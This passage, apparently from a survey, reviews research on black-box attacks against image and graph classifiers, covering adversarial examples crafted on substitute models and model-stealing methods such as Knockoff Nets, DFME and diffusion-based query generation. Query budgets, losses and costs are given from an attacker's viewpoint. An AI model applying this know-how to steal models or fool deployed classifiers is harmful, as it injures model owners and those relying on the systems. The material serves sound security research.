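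The researchers also concluded that the substitute's architecture has limited impact, though the effect looks somewhat larger in their results. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, transfer was 76% for a substitute with the target's exact architecture, 61% to 66% for other convolutional networks, and 43% to 54% for networks without convolutional layers. An attacker who knows only that the inputs are images would choose a convolutional network anyway, so not knowing the exact architecture lowers transfer by perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points.

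### What the attacker did know

The attacker in these experiments had no training records and could not inspect the model, but knew that it sorted handwritten digits into ten classes and took 28 by 28 greyscale images. They also had typical inputs, since the seeds for the Amazon and Google attacks and the 10,000 images that the researchers altered all came from MNIST.

The attack needed typical inputs. When Papernot and colleagues sent Gaussian noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. They attributed this to noise not representing the inputs the target was built for. A digit classifier has to give noise some label, but an attacker learns little from those labels about where the classifier separates a 4 from a 9. The attacker starts from seeds in the right region of the input space and uses Jacobian steps to explore outwards from there.

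Anyone can supply such seeds for digits in a few minutes. Traffic signs were more demanding. The group used 500 or 1,000 seeds from the target's own dataset to attack a local classifier with 43 kinds of sign, and 64% to 69% of the altered images transferred at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The bird service covers 200 species, so ten photographs of each would make 2,000 seeds, and six doublings would bring the total to 128,000 queries. The attacker would also need to find photographs of every species that matters to them.

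### Why the target makes the same mistake

A short calculation shows how little the two models need to have in common. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the substitute's and the target's cost at some image. The attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_S$, which changes the target's cost by approximately

$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{T,i}\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{S,i}).$$

If the entries of $g_T$ are all about the same size and the two gradients agree in sign at a fraction $a$ of the pixels, the sum is $(2a-1)\,\epsilon\,\|g_T\|_1$, where $\|g_T\|_1$ is the total of the entries' absolute values. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would have $a = 1$. With $a = 0.5$, the agreement is no better than chance and the perturbation has no effect. With $a = 0.6$, a step of 0.3 computed on the substitute has the same effect as a step of 0.06 computed on the target, so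 modest agreement is enough if the attacker can use a larger perturbation.

Papernot and colleagues measured this agreement on the digits. Two random sign patterns matched at about half of the pixels, while the substitute and target matched more often in the middle of the image, where the digit is. This match improved with more training rounds. Substitutes whose examples transferred poorly also agreed with the target at fewer pixels. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports a similar result for classifiers that separate 8s from 9s. Perturbations made on the substitute and the target were more alike when the angle between the two models' gradients was smaller. The size of the target's gradients also matters, as the formula suggests.

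*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the similar gradients of separately trained models to the data. Images contain faint patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Models trained on independent samples from one distribution tend to learn the same patterns, so an attack that reverses them to fool one model also works on the others. The paper reports that architectures that learn a dataset with these patterns more accurately are more susceptible to transferred examples. On this account, an attacker needs samples from the training distribution or a similar one, but not the actual training records.

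For simple models, the attacker may not need a substitute. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that shifting inputs along the line between the averages of two classes fools several kinds of model. An attacker can compute both averages from samples alone. But transfer is common rather than guaranteed. The same paper constructs a task on which adversarial examples don't transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, although both are vulnerable to their own attacks.

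### When the data and classes overlap only partly

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, asked what happens when the substitute and the target share only some of their classes and training images. They considered targets that outsiders can't query, such as a hospital system that judges pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might build a dataset of faces to try to fool it, but wouldn't know which of the many competing pain scales the hospital used.

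The researchers gave the substitute and the target the same architecture and the same amount of training data. They varied the share of classes the two models had in common and the share of images they had in common within those classes. They then crafted adversarial examples on the substitute with up to 1,000 small gradient steps, without querying the target, and measured how far the target's accuracy fell on the shared classes. The table shows how strongly the attack's success correlated with each kind of overlap, on a scale from −1 (a perfect downward trend) to 1 (a perfect upward trend).

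| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of tiny photographs) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of tiny photographs) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of larger photographs) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100, the attack tended to work better when the models had fewer classes in common, and on CIFAR-10, when they had fewer images in common. One would expect the opposite, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. On both 100-class datasets, they also found that results varied more from run to run when few classes overlapped. This variation hurts an attacker with only one attempt, who has to plan for a bad result even if the average is acceptable.

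They also offer the attacker a remedy. At each step, the attacker blanks out random sets of the substitute's classes, computes the perturbation for each of 100 such versions, and averages the results, so that the perturbation can't rely on any one class the target may lack. Success then barely depended on the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the number of shared images. An attacker can therefore test the method on two models of their own that share few classes and no images, and treat the success rate as a rough minimum for the real target.

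A correlation doesn't measure how many points of success an attacker would lose. In this study, "no shared images" still means images from the same dataset, so the attacker lacks the target's records but has its distribution, which is easier than lacking both. The strong correlations in the last two rows suggest that having the actual records helps at least somewhat even when the distribution is the same.

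Jalwana and colleagues also tested a change of source, using scraped photographs, and found that the number of classes had a clear effect. Attacks made with three local architectures, trained on two classes each, cut the accuracy of ImageNet models by 34%. When the same three were trained on about 25 classes, the attacks cut it by 54%, even though ten of those classes were not in ImageNet.

### Attacks with no queries and a handful of images

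An attacker who can't query the target can't use it to label anything and has to rely on whatever examples they hold. Researchers call this the no-box setting. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) formally define this setting as giving the attacker a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, for example one from the same distribution, and a broad family of models to which the target belongs. Their attack trains a generator of perturbations against a classifier from that family, while the classifier learns to resist them. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this game has an equilibrium at which the generator does as well as possible against whichever model in the family is hardest to fool.

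Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, allowed the attacker at most 20 images, from two classes. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them, and adversarial examples crafted on it left eight ImageNet models with an average accuracy of 81%. So they instead trained an auto-encoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs an image. It had to turn every image from one class into the same fixed image from that class, and likewise for the other class. It could succeed only by learning what distinguishes the two classes. Examples crafted on these auto-encoders lowered the average accuracy to 31%, compared with 36% for examples from a standard classifier trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet images.

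That comparison slightly favours the small networks, since their attack included an extra stage designed to improve transfer and the standard classifier's apparently did not. The result on a commercial system is more persuasive. Li and colleagues used ten face images per substitute to attack Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%. A face model trained on millions of images lowered it to 14.29%. With a slightly smaller perturbation, 0.08 instead of 0.1, accuracy fell to 33.67% with the small substitutes and 21.85% with the large model, so the large dataset helped more when the attacker could change the images less.

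In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain why so few images can be enough. The first layers of an image classifier detect simple features such as edges and colours, and they turn out much the same whether the classifier is trained on a thousand images or a million. The deeper layers need far more data. The group trained a classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images, about one per class, and attacked only its first layer. They changed a picture so that the layer's output resembled its output for a picture of another class, and made the change robust to errors in their copy of that layer.

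Attacking the whole small network reduced the accuracy of seven ImageNet models from 67% to 50%, and attacking its first layer reduced it to 17%. A basic attack on a network trained on the full dataset reduced it to 14%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that having only 1,000 images loses about three points. But a method designed for transfer, applied to the fully trained network, reduced accuracy to 10%, so the loss from having only 1,000 images is closer to eight points.

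Sun and colleagues also tried a first layer from a network trained on STL-10, which they treat as out-of-distribution data. It did slightly better than the original, leaving 16%. But STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker whose images come from elsewhere. All of these results use a perturbation limit of 0.1, twice the usual limit for ImageNet.

### What a benchmark of current attacks found

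Newer attacks usually craft each example on an ensemble of several models, then send the target a few queries to work out how much weight to give each model. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared such attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under equal query budgets. They varied whether the substitutes belonged to the same architectural family as the target and whether the target had some protection against adversarial examples. They also included simple methods that weight all substitutes equally as baselines.

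The choice of substitutes mattered most. Transfer was high when they came from the target's family and dropped sharply when they didn't. Brau and colleagues conclude that the similarity between substitute and target accounts for most of the gains that earlier papers credited to better algorithms. Those papers had also used from 3 to 20 substitutes, which makes their success rates hard to compare. The specialised attacks did worse than the simple baselines in all the scenarios.

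Protected targets remain difficult to attack. Their owners mostly rely on adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Papernot and colleagues had already found that this works if the training perturbations are large enough. A digit classifier trained with perturbations of 0.15 misclassified 71% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute at a strength of 0.4. One trained with perturbations of 0.3 misclassified only 10% at that strength, and 1.3% at a strength of 0.3. The weaker training also made the first classifier look safer than it was, because an attack using its own gradients at 0.4 succeeded only 43% of the time. That training had flattened the gradients near the training images without moving the decision boundary far enough away.

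Richards and colleagues found that adversarial training can lower the target's accuracy under attack, by up to 5.9 points, when the target and substitute share few classes. They also trained the substitute adversarially, however, so the target may have become weaker or the attack stronger. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 protected CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood direct attack, took substitutes from across the ranking, and found that a substitute's robustness made no significant difference to transfer. An attacker facing a protected target may therefore gain little by choosing the most robust substitute.

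The benchmark's most surprising result is that adjusting the ensemble's weights in response to the target's answers never beat leaving the weights equal. Attackers did better if they used their queries only to check whether an attempt had worked and tried again if it hadn't.

Queries can still be useful to an attacker who has substitutes. Suya and colleagues, for instance, saved most of their queries by trying transfer first and starting a full search only where it failed. Brau and colleagues also didn't test queries that train a substitute from almost nothing, as in the 2016 attack. They used ready-made classifiers for the same benchmark tasks as the targets, and an attacker who has those already has much of the information that could be learned from the target's labels.

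## Copying a classifier without its training data

A copy that has to replace the bird service needs to be much better than the digit-reading substitutes, and what counts as better depends on the attacker's purpose. Suppose the service often mistakes young tree sparrows for house sparrows. A company building a rival product cares about accuracy, so it wants its copy to name these birds correctly. Someone who plans to craft adversarial examples or run membership inference on the copy cares about fidelity and wants it to repeat the mistake, so that their findings carry over to the service. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two aims conflict whenever the target makes errors.

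A copy's accuracy sets only loose limits on its fidelity. If the target is right on 95.5% of test images and the copy on 88.1%, both are right on at least 83.6% and they disagree on at least 7.4%, so the copy's fidelity is between 83.6% and 92.6%. Most studies of copying report only accuracy, and they measure it on test images from the target's own dataset, which the attacker wouldn't have.

### Noise and unrelated photographs

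An attacker without any data can send random pixels. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-10 and one for SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. The SVHN copy reached 84.1%, against 96.2% for the target. Truong and colleagues suspect that digits are an easier task. Papernot and colleagues' substitutes had learned nothing from noise, even on digits. However, those substitutes were trained only on the target's labels, while Truong and colleagues' copies were trained on its full scores.

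Real photographs of other things are usually better queries. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Knockoff Nets, in 2019. As *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes it, the attacker doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends a sample of ImageNet pictures, records the full scores, and uses the pictures and scores to train a copy that starts from a public pretrained network. An adaptive version uses the copy's current loss to choose the next pictures. The original targets included a classifier of 200 bird species and one that grades eye scans for diabetic damage. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) summarises a later re-evaluation in which the attack worked well even when the copy's architecture differed from the target's,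 provided both had started from pretrained networks. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a test attack, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) compares queries that use noise or unrelated images with a method that generates its queries. The table gives the accuracy of each copy in percent. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

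| Target's dataset | Target | Noise | Other real images | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04 | 37.59 | 47.26 (handwritten digits) | 82.9 |
| SVHN | 95.25 | 77.68 | 92.77 (CIFAR-10) | 94.32 |
| GTSRB | 97.43 | 18.61 | 89.86 (CIFAR-10) | 88.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26 | 10.00 | 82.56 (CIFAR-100) | 89.85 |

They also tried the Jacobian method of Papernot and colleagues with 100 seeds from the target's distribution. It reached 62.65% on Fashion-MNIST but at most 25.11% on the other three datasets, and on SVHN it did worse than noise. Its queries stay close to the seeds, so the copy learns little about the rest of the input space.

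Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that generated queries work better than real but unrelated pictures. Their table shows one exception, where the copy of the traffic-sign model did slightly better with CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. That attack sent 50,000 pictures, while MAZE used 30 million queries. Their result for the CIFAR-10 model also depends on how well the attacker trains the copy. Truong and colleagues also copied a CIFAR-10 model using CIFAR-100 pictures, with at most 50,000 different ones, and reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%. An attacker who can find pictures this similar has little reason to generate any. When Truong and colleagues used less suitable pictures, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 copies fell as low as 37.2%. Researchers developed data-free extraction for such cases.

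### Generating the queries

A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. In data-free extraction, the attacker trains a generator $h$ alongside the copy $g$, and rewards it for images on which the copy and the target $f$ disagree. Truong and colleagues' method, DFME, repeats four steps:

1. Feed random numbers to the generator to produce a batch of images.
2. Send the images to the target and measure how far its scores are from the copy's.
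3. Adjust the generator so that this disagreement grows.
4. Generate five new batches, query the target with them, and adjust the copy after each one so that the disagreement shrinks.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{g}\,\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[L\big(f(h(z)),\,g(h(z))\big)\big],$$

where $L$ is a loss that measures the disagreement. The generator never has to learn what a real photograph looks like. It only has to find inputs that the copy still gets wrong, and these change as the copy improves. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between the final images and the training data.

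Step 4 is ordinary training, because the target's answers don't depend on the copy's parameters. Step 3 is harder. To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change with each of its parameters, and part of that effect passes through the target. The chain rule splits the calculation in two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_h} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_h}.$$

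Because the attacker owns the generator, they can compute the second factor exactly. They estimate the first from queries along random directions, as in the search for adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a generator can have millions of parameters, so estimating the slope for the image takes far fewer queries than estimating it directly for the parameters.

With $m$ directions, each gradient estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image, one for the image and one for a small step in each direction. Truong and colleagues use a single direction, $m=1$. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient averages only about 0.014 in absolute value, but comparing the two answers at least gives the step the correct sign. When they flipped the sign at random half the time, the copy never got above 20% accuracy. More directions give a better estimate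 but leave fewer queries for training the copy, which gets five of every seven queries with $m=1$ and five of every 16 with $m=10$. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

### The choice of loss

The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\log\frac{f_i(x)}{g_i(x)},$$

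which MAZE uses. When the copy is nearly right, this loss is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so its slope shrinks along with the gap. The generator then gets hardly any guidance just when the remaining errors are hardest to find. DFME instead adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits:

$$L_{1} = \sum_i |v_i(x) - s_i(x)|,$$

where $v_i$ are the target's logits and $s_i$ the copy's. The slope of this loss fades much more slowly. Switching from KL divergence to it raised the copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

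The API returns probabilities, which determine the logits only up to an additive constant. Truong and colleagues estimate the logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of the logarithms. Suppose the true logits are 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and their logarithms are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. Subtracting the average, −2.143, recovers 2, 0 and −2. This works because the true logits average zero. For the three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, the average was also almost exactly zero. Without the correction, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2%.

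### Accuracy, cost and replication

DFME's copy of the CIFAR-10 model reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the target. On SVHN, the copy reached 95.2% after only 2 million queries, one point below the target.

The CIFAR-10 model was trained on 50,000 images, and the attacker sent 20 million queries, 400 times as many. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000, those queries would cost $48,000. The cost matters less if the model runs on the attacker's own device. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also contrasts the millions of queries this kind of attack needs with the thousands needed by Knockoff Nets. With 100 of the target's training images to guide the generator, Kariyappa and colleagues reached 90% of the target's accuracy with between 2 and 24 times fewer queries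 than without them.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these figures. Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE from its description, after its authors declined to share their code, and got 45.6% on CIFAR-10 instead of the published 89.85%. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reran DFME with 30 million queries and got 59.09%, also below the published figure.

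Part of that gap may come from the scale of the pixel values. The generators produce values between −1 and 1, and Nguyen and colleagues did not rescale the target's data to match, because an attacker would rarely know the range the target expects. Truong and colleagues also warn that accuracy can depend heavily on the training settings, and their query counts leave out the queries needed to find good ones. The published accuracies are therefore closer to what the method can do under favourable conditions than to what an attacker who doesn't know the target should expect.

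### When only labels come back

The attacker can't estimate the generator's gradient in this way from hard labels, which rarely change when an image changes slightly. Later methods compute the gradient from the attacker's own models instead. In *DisGUIDE*, which Rosenthal and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker trains two copies and rewards the generator for images on which the copies disagree. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong about the target. The attacker can compute the gradient exactly from the two copies, and every query goes towards training them. However, the generator misses any error that both copies share. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) also trains two copies.

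An earlier hard-label method, DFMS-HL, trains its generator to imitate pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. *Dual Student Networks* objects that this breaks the data-free setting. Strictly speaking it does, but anyone can draw such shapes without knowing what the target does, so the attacker learns nothing from them about the training data.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, DisGUIDE reached 81.82% on CIFAR-10 with 10 million label-only queries. That is well above their result for DFME, which used full scores and three times as many queries.

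### Which version of the copy to keep

A copy's accuracy can rise and fall sharply during data-free extraction. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. Every time the generator changes, the copy has to learn from a different kind of image and may forget what it learned from the previous kind.

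The owner of a model would save many versions during training and keep the one that scores best on held-out images. An attacker without in-distribution images can't do this. They can check how often the copy agrees with the target on generated images, but the generator keeps producing images that are hard for the current copy, so this is a poor guide to how often the two agree on ordinary photographs. The attacker therefore keeps whatever version they have when the query budget runs out.

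A small amount of data would solve the problem. With 200 suitable photographs, the attacker could have the target label each one once and compare every saved version of the copy with those labels. At 70% agreement, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a copy that agrees with the target 51% of the time from one that agrees 74% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues try to reduce the swings themselves. Their method, MetaDFME, keeps a base generator with parameters $\theta$. In each round, the attacker makes a temporary version of it, trains that version for two steps on the disagreement between the current copies, and uses it to produce the queries. The base generator then moves only part of the way towards the temporary version's parameters $\hat\theta$:

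$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat\theta - \theta).$$

The base generator gradually learns what useful images have in common across rounds, and the temporary version adds whatever the current copies need. This should make successive batches more alike. As in MAZE, the attacker also retrains the copies on stored queries from earlier rounds, which requires no additional queries to the target.

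The table shows the average accuracy in each quarter of a 10-million-query attack on the CIFAR-10 model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the query budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90 ± 3.48 | 54.39 ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20 ± 2.01 | 76.37 ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40 ± 0.80 | 81.52 ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94 ± 0.73 | 82.95 ± 0.35 |

After a rougher start, MetaDFME is more accurate and steadier than DisGUIDE, finishing at 85.24% compared with 81.82%. On CIFAR-100, MetaDFME finishes at 56.42% and DisGUIDE at 50.21%, for a target with 77.28%. However, both methods are less steady than the intervals suggest. In the third quarter of its budget, DisGUIDE dropped to 51.43%, far below the 73.40 ± 0.80 in the table, so the intervals seem to describe the average and not how bad a single version can be.

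The lack of test data also makes it harder for an attacker to choose settings. Nguyen and colleagues trained the temporary generator for two steps, after finding that one, two and five steps gave final accuracies of 81.00%, 85.24% and 83.22%. An attacker who couldn't measure accuracy might have chosen one step, which would have given slightly worse results than DisGUIDE.

### Using a public image generator

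The attacks described so far start with an untrained generator, whose first images are noise. Companies have since released image generators that turn a written description into a realistic picture. An attacker can use one to make realistic pictures of birds without collecting any photographs.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, do this with Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator. They use the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the name of a class, make 200,000 images per dataset, and shrink them to the target's input size. They first train the copy on these images, using the prompted class as the label. They then send some of the images to the target and continue training the copy on the target's outputs.

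The copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 80.6% accuracy before the first query and 81.51% after 5,000 hard-label queries, against 93.92% for the target. Nearly all of its ability came from the image generator, and the target's labels added about one point. In another test, the target classified ten kinds of bird, and the copy reached 73.64% with only 30 queries. Three labels per species are too few to account for much of that accuracy.

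It is debatable whether this counts as copying. A classifier trained without queries contains nothing from the target, however accurate it is. Shi and colleagues' extraction results measure accuracy, not fidelity, so they don't show how many of the target's errors the copy repeats. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants a rival product, and the result suggests that such a company may not need the target at all.

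Querying the target helps much more when it returns full scores. The same 5,000 queries then raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy to 88.8%, about what DFME reported after 20 million queries to a slightly different target. Queries also help more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, 150,000 hard-label queries raised the copy's accuracy from 45.5% to 60.51%, still far below the target's 79.89%.

To write the prompts, the attacker has to know what the classes are called. That is easy if the bird service returns species names and impossible if it returns only code numbers. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, search for useful images instead. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from an internal array of 16,384 numbers. Their attack varies these numbers, looking for pictures about which the target is uncertain, and then queries a cluster of slight variations around each one. The uncertainty measure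 is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i f_i(x)\log f_i(x),$$

which is highest when the target's scores are evenly spread and therefore points to pictures near a decision boundary.

Thesia and Suthar report fidelity. The table compares DiMEx with Knockoff Nets when the target returns only labels, in percent agreement.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | CIFAR-10, DiMEx | CIFAR-100, Knockoff Nets | CIFAR-100, DiMEx |
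|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.4 | 41.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| 100,000 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 55.0 | 59.4 |

Good starting images help most when queries are scarce. By 100,000 queries, at least one older method had overtaken DiMEx on four of the study's five datasets.

Two details make these results hard to interpret. If the target returns a single label, the entropy is always zero and can't guide the search, yet the paper reports hard-label results without explaining what replaces it. The advantage may come simply from sending realistic pictures. The paper also reports 85.2% agreement for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, but DFME needs full scores, and Truong and colleagues used about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy. The comparison with Knockoff Nets is probably more reliable than the one with DFME.

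Both papers describe their attacks as data-free. The attacker has no photographs, but the generator was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the web, and the photographs in CIFAR-10 came from the web too. Neither paper tests whether the two collections overlap. Exact duplicates probably matter less than whether the generator was trained on many images of the same kind, as it certainly was for cats, lorries and common birds.

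A fairer test would use a target whose training images have no close public equivalent, such as X-ray scans of one manufacturer's machine parts. Thesia and Suthar mention medical and industrial imaging as the fields where Knockoff Nets lacks suitable pictures, but all five of their datasets are public benchmarks of house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. For the bird service, a generator could produce good pictures of house sparrows but might draw the wrong bird when asked for an obscure warbler. The target's label would often reveal the mistake, but the attacker would still have no good pictures of the warbler.

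### Copying a graph model with public graphs

Public data can also be enough to copy models that don't handle images. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied GraphCLIP, a 128-million-parameter model that classifies items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations or products bought together. Its developers trained it on five large graphs from academic publishing, online shopping and social media, and on written summaries that the attacker doesn't have.

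GraphCLIP's graph encoder turns an item and its surroundings into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their content. A separate text encoder embeds a description of each class, and GraphCLIP predicts the class whose embedding is most similar to the item's. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the graph encoder's embeddings and already has the text encoder, which is public. They train a smaller graph encoder to reproduce the embeddings by minimising the squared difference, and pair it with the text encoder. Each query gives this attacker far more information than a label or ten class scores would.

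The paper's main result, an accuracy loss of only 0.15 percentage points, comes from a test in which the attacker queried with the graphs GraphCLIP was trained on. In a harder test, the attacker didn't know which graphs those were and used three other public ones, covering children's books, sports products and computer science publications. The table gives the fidelity of three types of copy, averaged over seven graphs that neither attacker had used in queries.

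| Copy | Parameters | Queries from the target's training graphs | Queries from other public graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | 11.1 million | 85.8% | 82.8% |
| Graph attention network | 2.9 million | 83.0% | 78.6% |
| Graph convolutional network | 1.0 million | 80.2% | 67.8% |

When the training graphs were unknown, fidelity fell by 3 points for the largest copy and by more than 12 for the smallest. The drop varied by subject. None of the three public graphs came from social media, and on a graph of Instagram users the smallest copy's fidelity fell from 81% to 49%. On a graph of history books, which are similar to the children's books in the queries, the largest copy's fidelity fell by less than half a point.

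Another of their experiments compared queries from two graphs that GraphCLIP had trained on. With 1,000 queries from PubMed, a graph of medical papers, the graph attention network agreed with the target on 64% of items in three test graphs. With 1,000 queries from a graph of arXiv papers, it agreed on 83%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the queries resemble the test graphs. The attacker may therefore do better with a public graph similar to the data they want to classify than with some of the target's training data.

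The results also show that a copy can match the original's accuracy without perfect fidelity. On Cora, a graph of research papers, the largest copy made with other public graphs classified 67.16% of papers correctly, compared with 64.94% for GraphCLIP, but the two disagreed on about one paper in seven. The copy would work well as a replacement, but an attacker using it to study GraphCLIP's mistakes would miss some and find others that GraphCLIP doesn't make.

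## What knowledge of the training data is worth

The copies of GraphCLIP agreed with the original most often when the attacker's queries resembled the test graphs. This partly follows from how researchers define error. If $g$ is a copy of a target $f$, its error is

$$\mathrm{Err}_D(g) = \Pr_{x\sim D}[g(x)\neq f(x)],$$

or one minus its fidelity, so it also depends on the distribution $D$. An attacker who has no photographs from the bird service's users has to measure the error on inputs from some other distribution $Q$, which gives them $\mathrm{Err}_Q(g)$ instead.

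The two errors are only loosely related. If no input is more than $M$ times as common under $D$ as under $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{Err}_D(g) \le M\cdot\mathrm{Err}_Q(g).$$

With $M = 10$, a copy that disagrees with the target on 0.5% of the attacker's inputs disagrees on at most 5% of the users' photographs. But if the attacker sends random pixels, $M$ is so large that the bound is useless, because random pixels almost never form a photograph. An attacker who doesn't know $D$ also can't calculate $M$.

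### Learning by asking questions

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analysed what a learner can find out through membership queries, which ask whether an input of the learner's choice belongs to an unknown set. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model thief is in the same position. Because such a learner can make up any input, including ones that $D$ would never produce, theorists often measure its error without reference to $D$. For a linear classifier, for example, they may use the distance between the true weights and the learned ones.

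Choosing the inputs can save a lot of queries. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose score, between 0 and 1, is above a secret threshold. Someone who only sees decisions on random applicants needs roughly $1/\epsilon$ decisions to get the error down to $\epsilon$, or about a thousand for an error of 0.1%. Someone who can submit any score can use binary search, which takes about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ queries, or about ten for the same error.

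Those ten queries narrow the threshold to an interval about 0.001 wide, say from 0.500 to 0.501. If applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the copy is wrong about at most 0.1% of them. But if all the applicants score between 0.5002 and 0.5008, the copy could be wrong about most of them. The attacker can fix this with ten more queries, which shrink the interval to about a millionth. The attacker needs so few extra queries to make up for not knowing the distribution because they know that the lender uses a single threshold.

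The same is true of linear classifiers with many features. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied them in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), with spam filters as their main example. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and searches between them for the boundary. Jagielski and colleagues list this among the attacks that can produce a functionally equivalent copy from labels alone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that their methods beat Lowd and Meek's and that $0.09 worth of Amazon queries, about 900 at the price they list, was enough to copy most of the linear classifiers they tested.

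Membership queries are much less useful when the target could behave in almost any way. Angluin showed that if the target answers "no" to all but one of $N$ possible inputs, a learner may need $N-1$ membership queries to find the exception. Jagielski and colleagues built a similar problem into small neural networks. If each input feature can take $p$ values, a two-layer network of width $3k$ can return zero on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of inputs. With 256 brightness levels and $k=3$, the network is nine neurons wide, but an attacker may need about 17 million queries to find an input with a nonzero output, even if the target returns logits.

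Samples from $D$ make this much easier. If the exceptional inputs are common in $D$, the attacker will soon come across one. If they are very rare in $D$, missing them hardly affects the copy's fidelity.

An attacker also needs $D$ to know when to stop. Angluin studied a learner who can propose a complete answer and ask a teacher for an input on which it is wrong. No ordinary API offers this, but she showed that random samples can take the teacher's place. If a copy agrees with the target on 300 random samples from $D$, the attacker can be 95% confident that its error is below 1%. The attacker can't replace this test with a check that the two models agree on every input, because Jagielski and colleagues show that such a check is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently in every case), even with the parameters of both models.

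### A boundary with irrelevant parts

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple example to show what an attacker loses by not knowing which inputs matter. The target model sorts points in a plane into two classes, separated by the line $y = \alpha x$. The horizontal position $x$ runs from 0 to 100, but only points with $x$ between 20 and 80 resemble the training data. The attacker wants to copy the boundary within that range but doesn't know where the range begins or ends.

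The researchers keep the boundary between 20 and 80 the same and make it more complicated elsewhere. Each new line adds two parameters, a slope and an intercept.

| Boundary outside the relevant range | Parameters to learn | Boundary points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same line continues | 1 | 2 |
| One new line on each side | 5 | 6 |
| Two new lines on each side | 9 | 10 |

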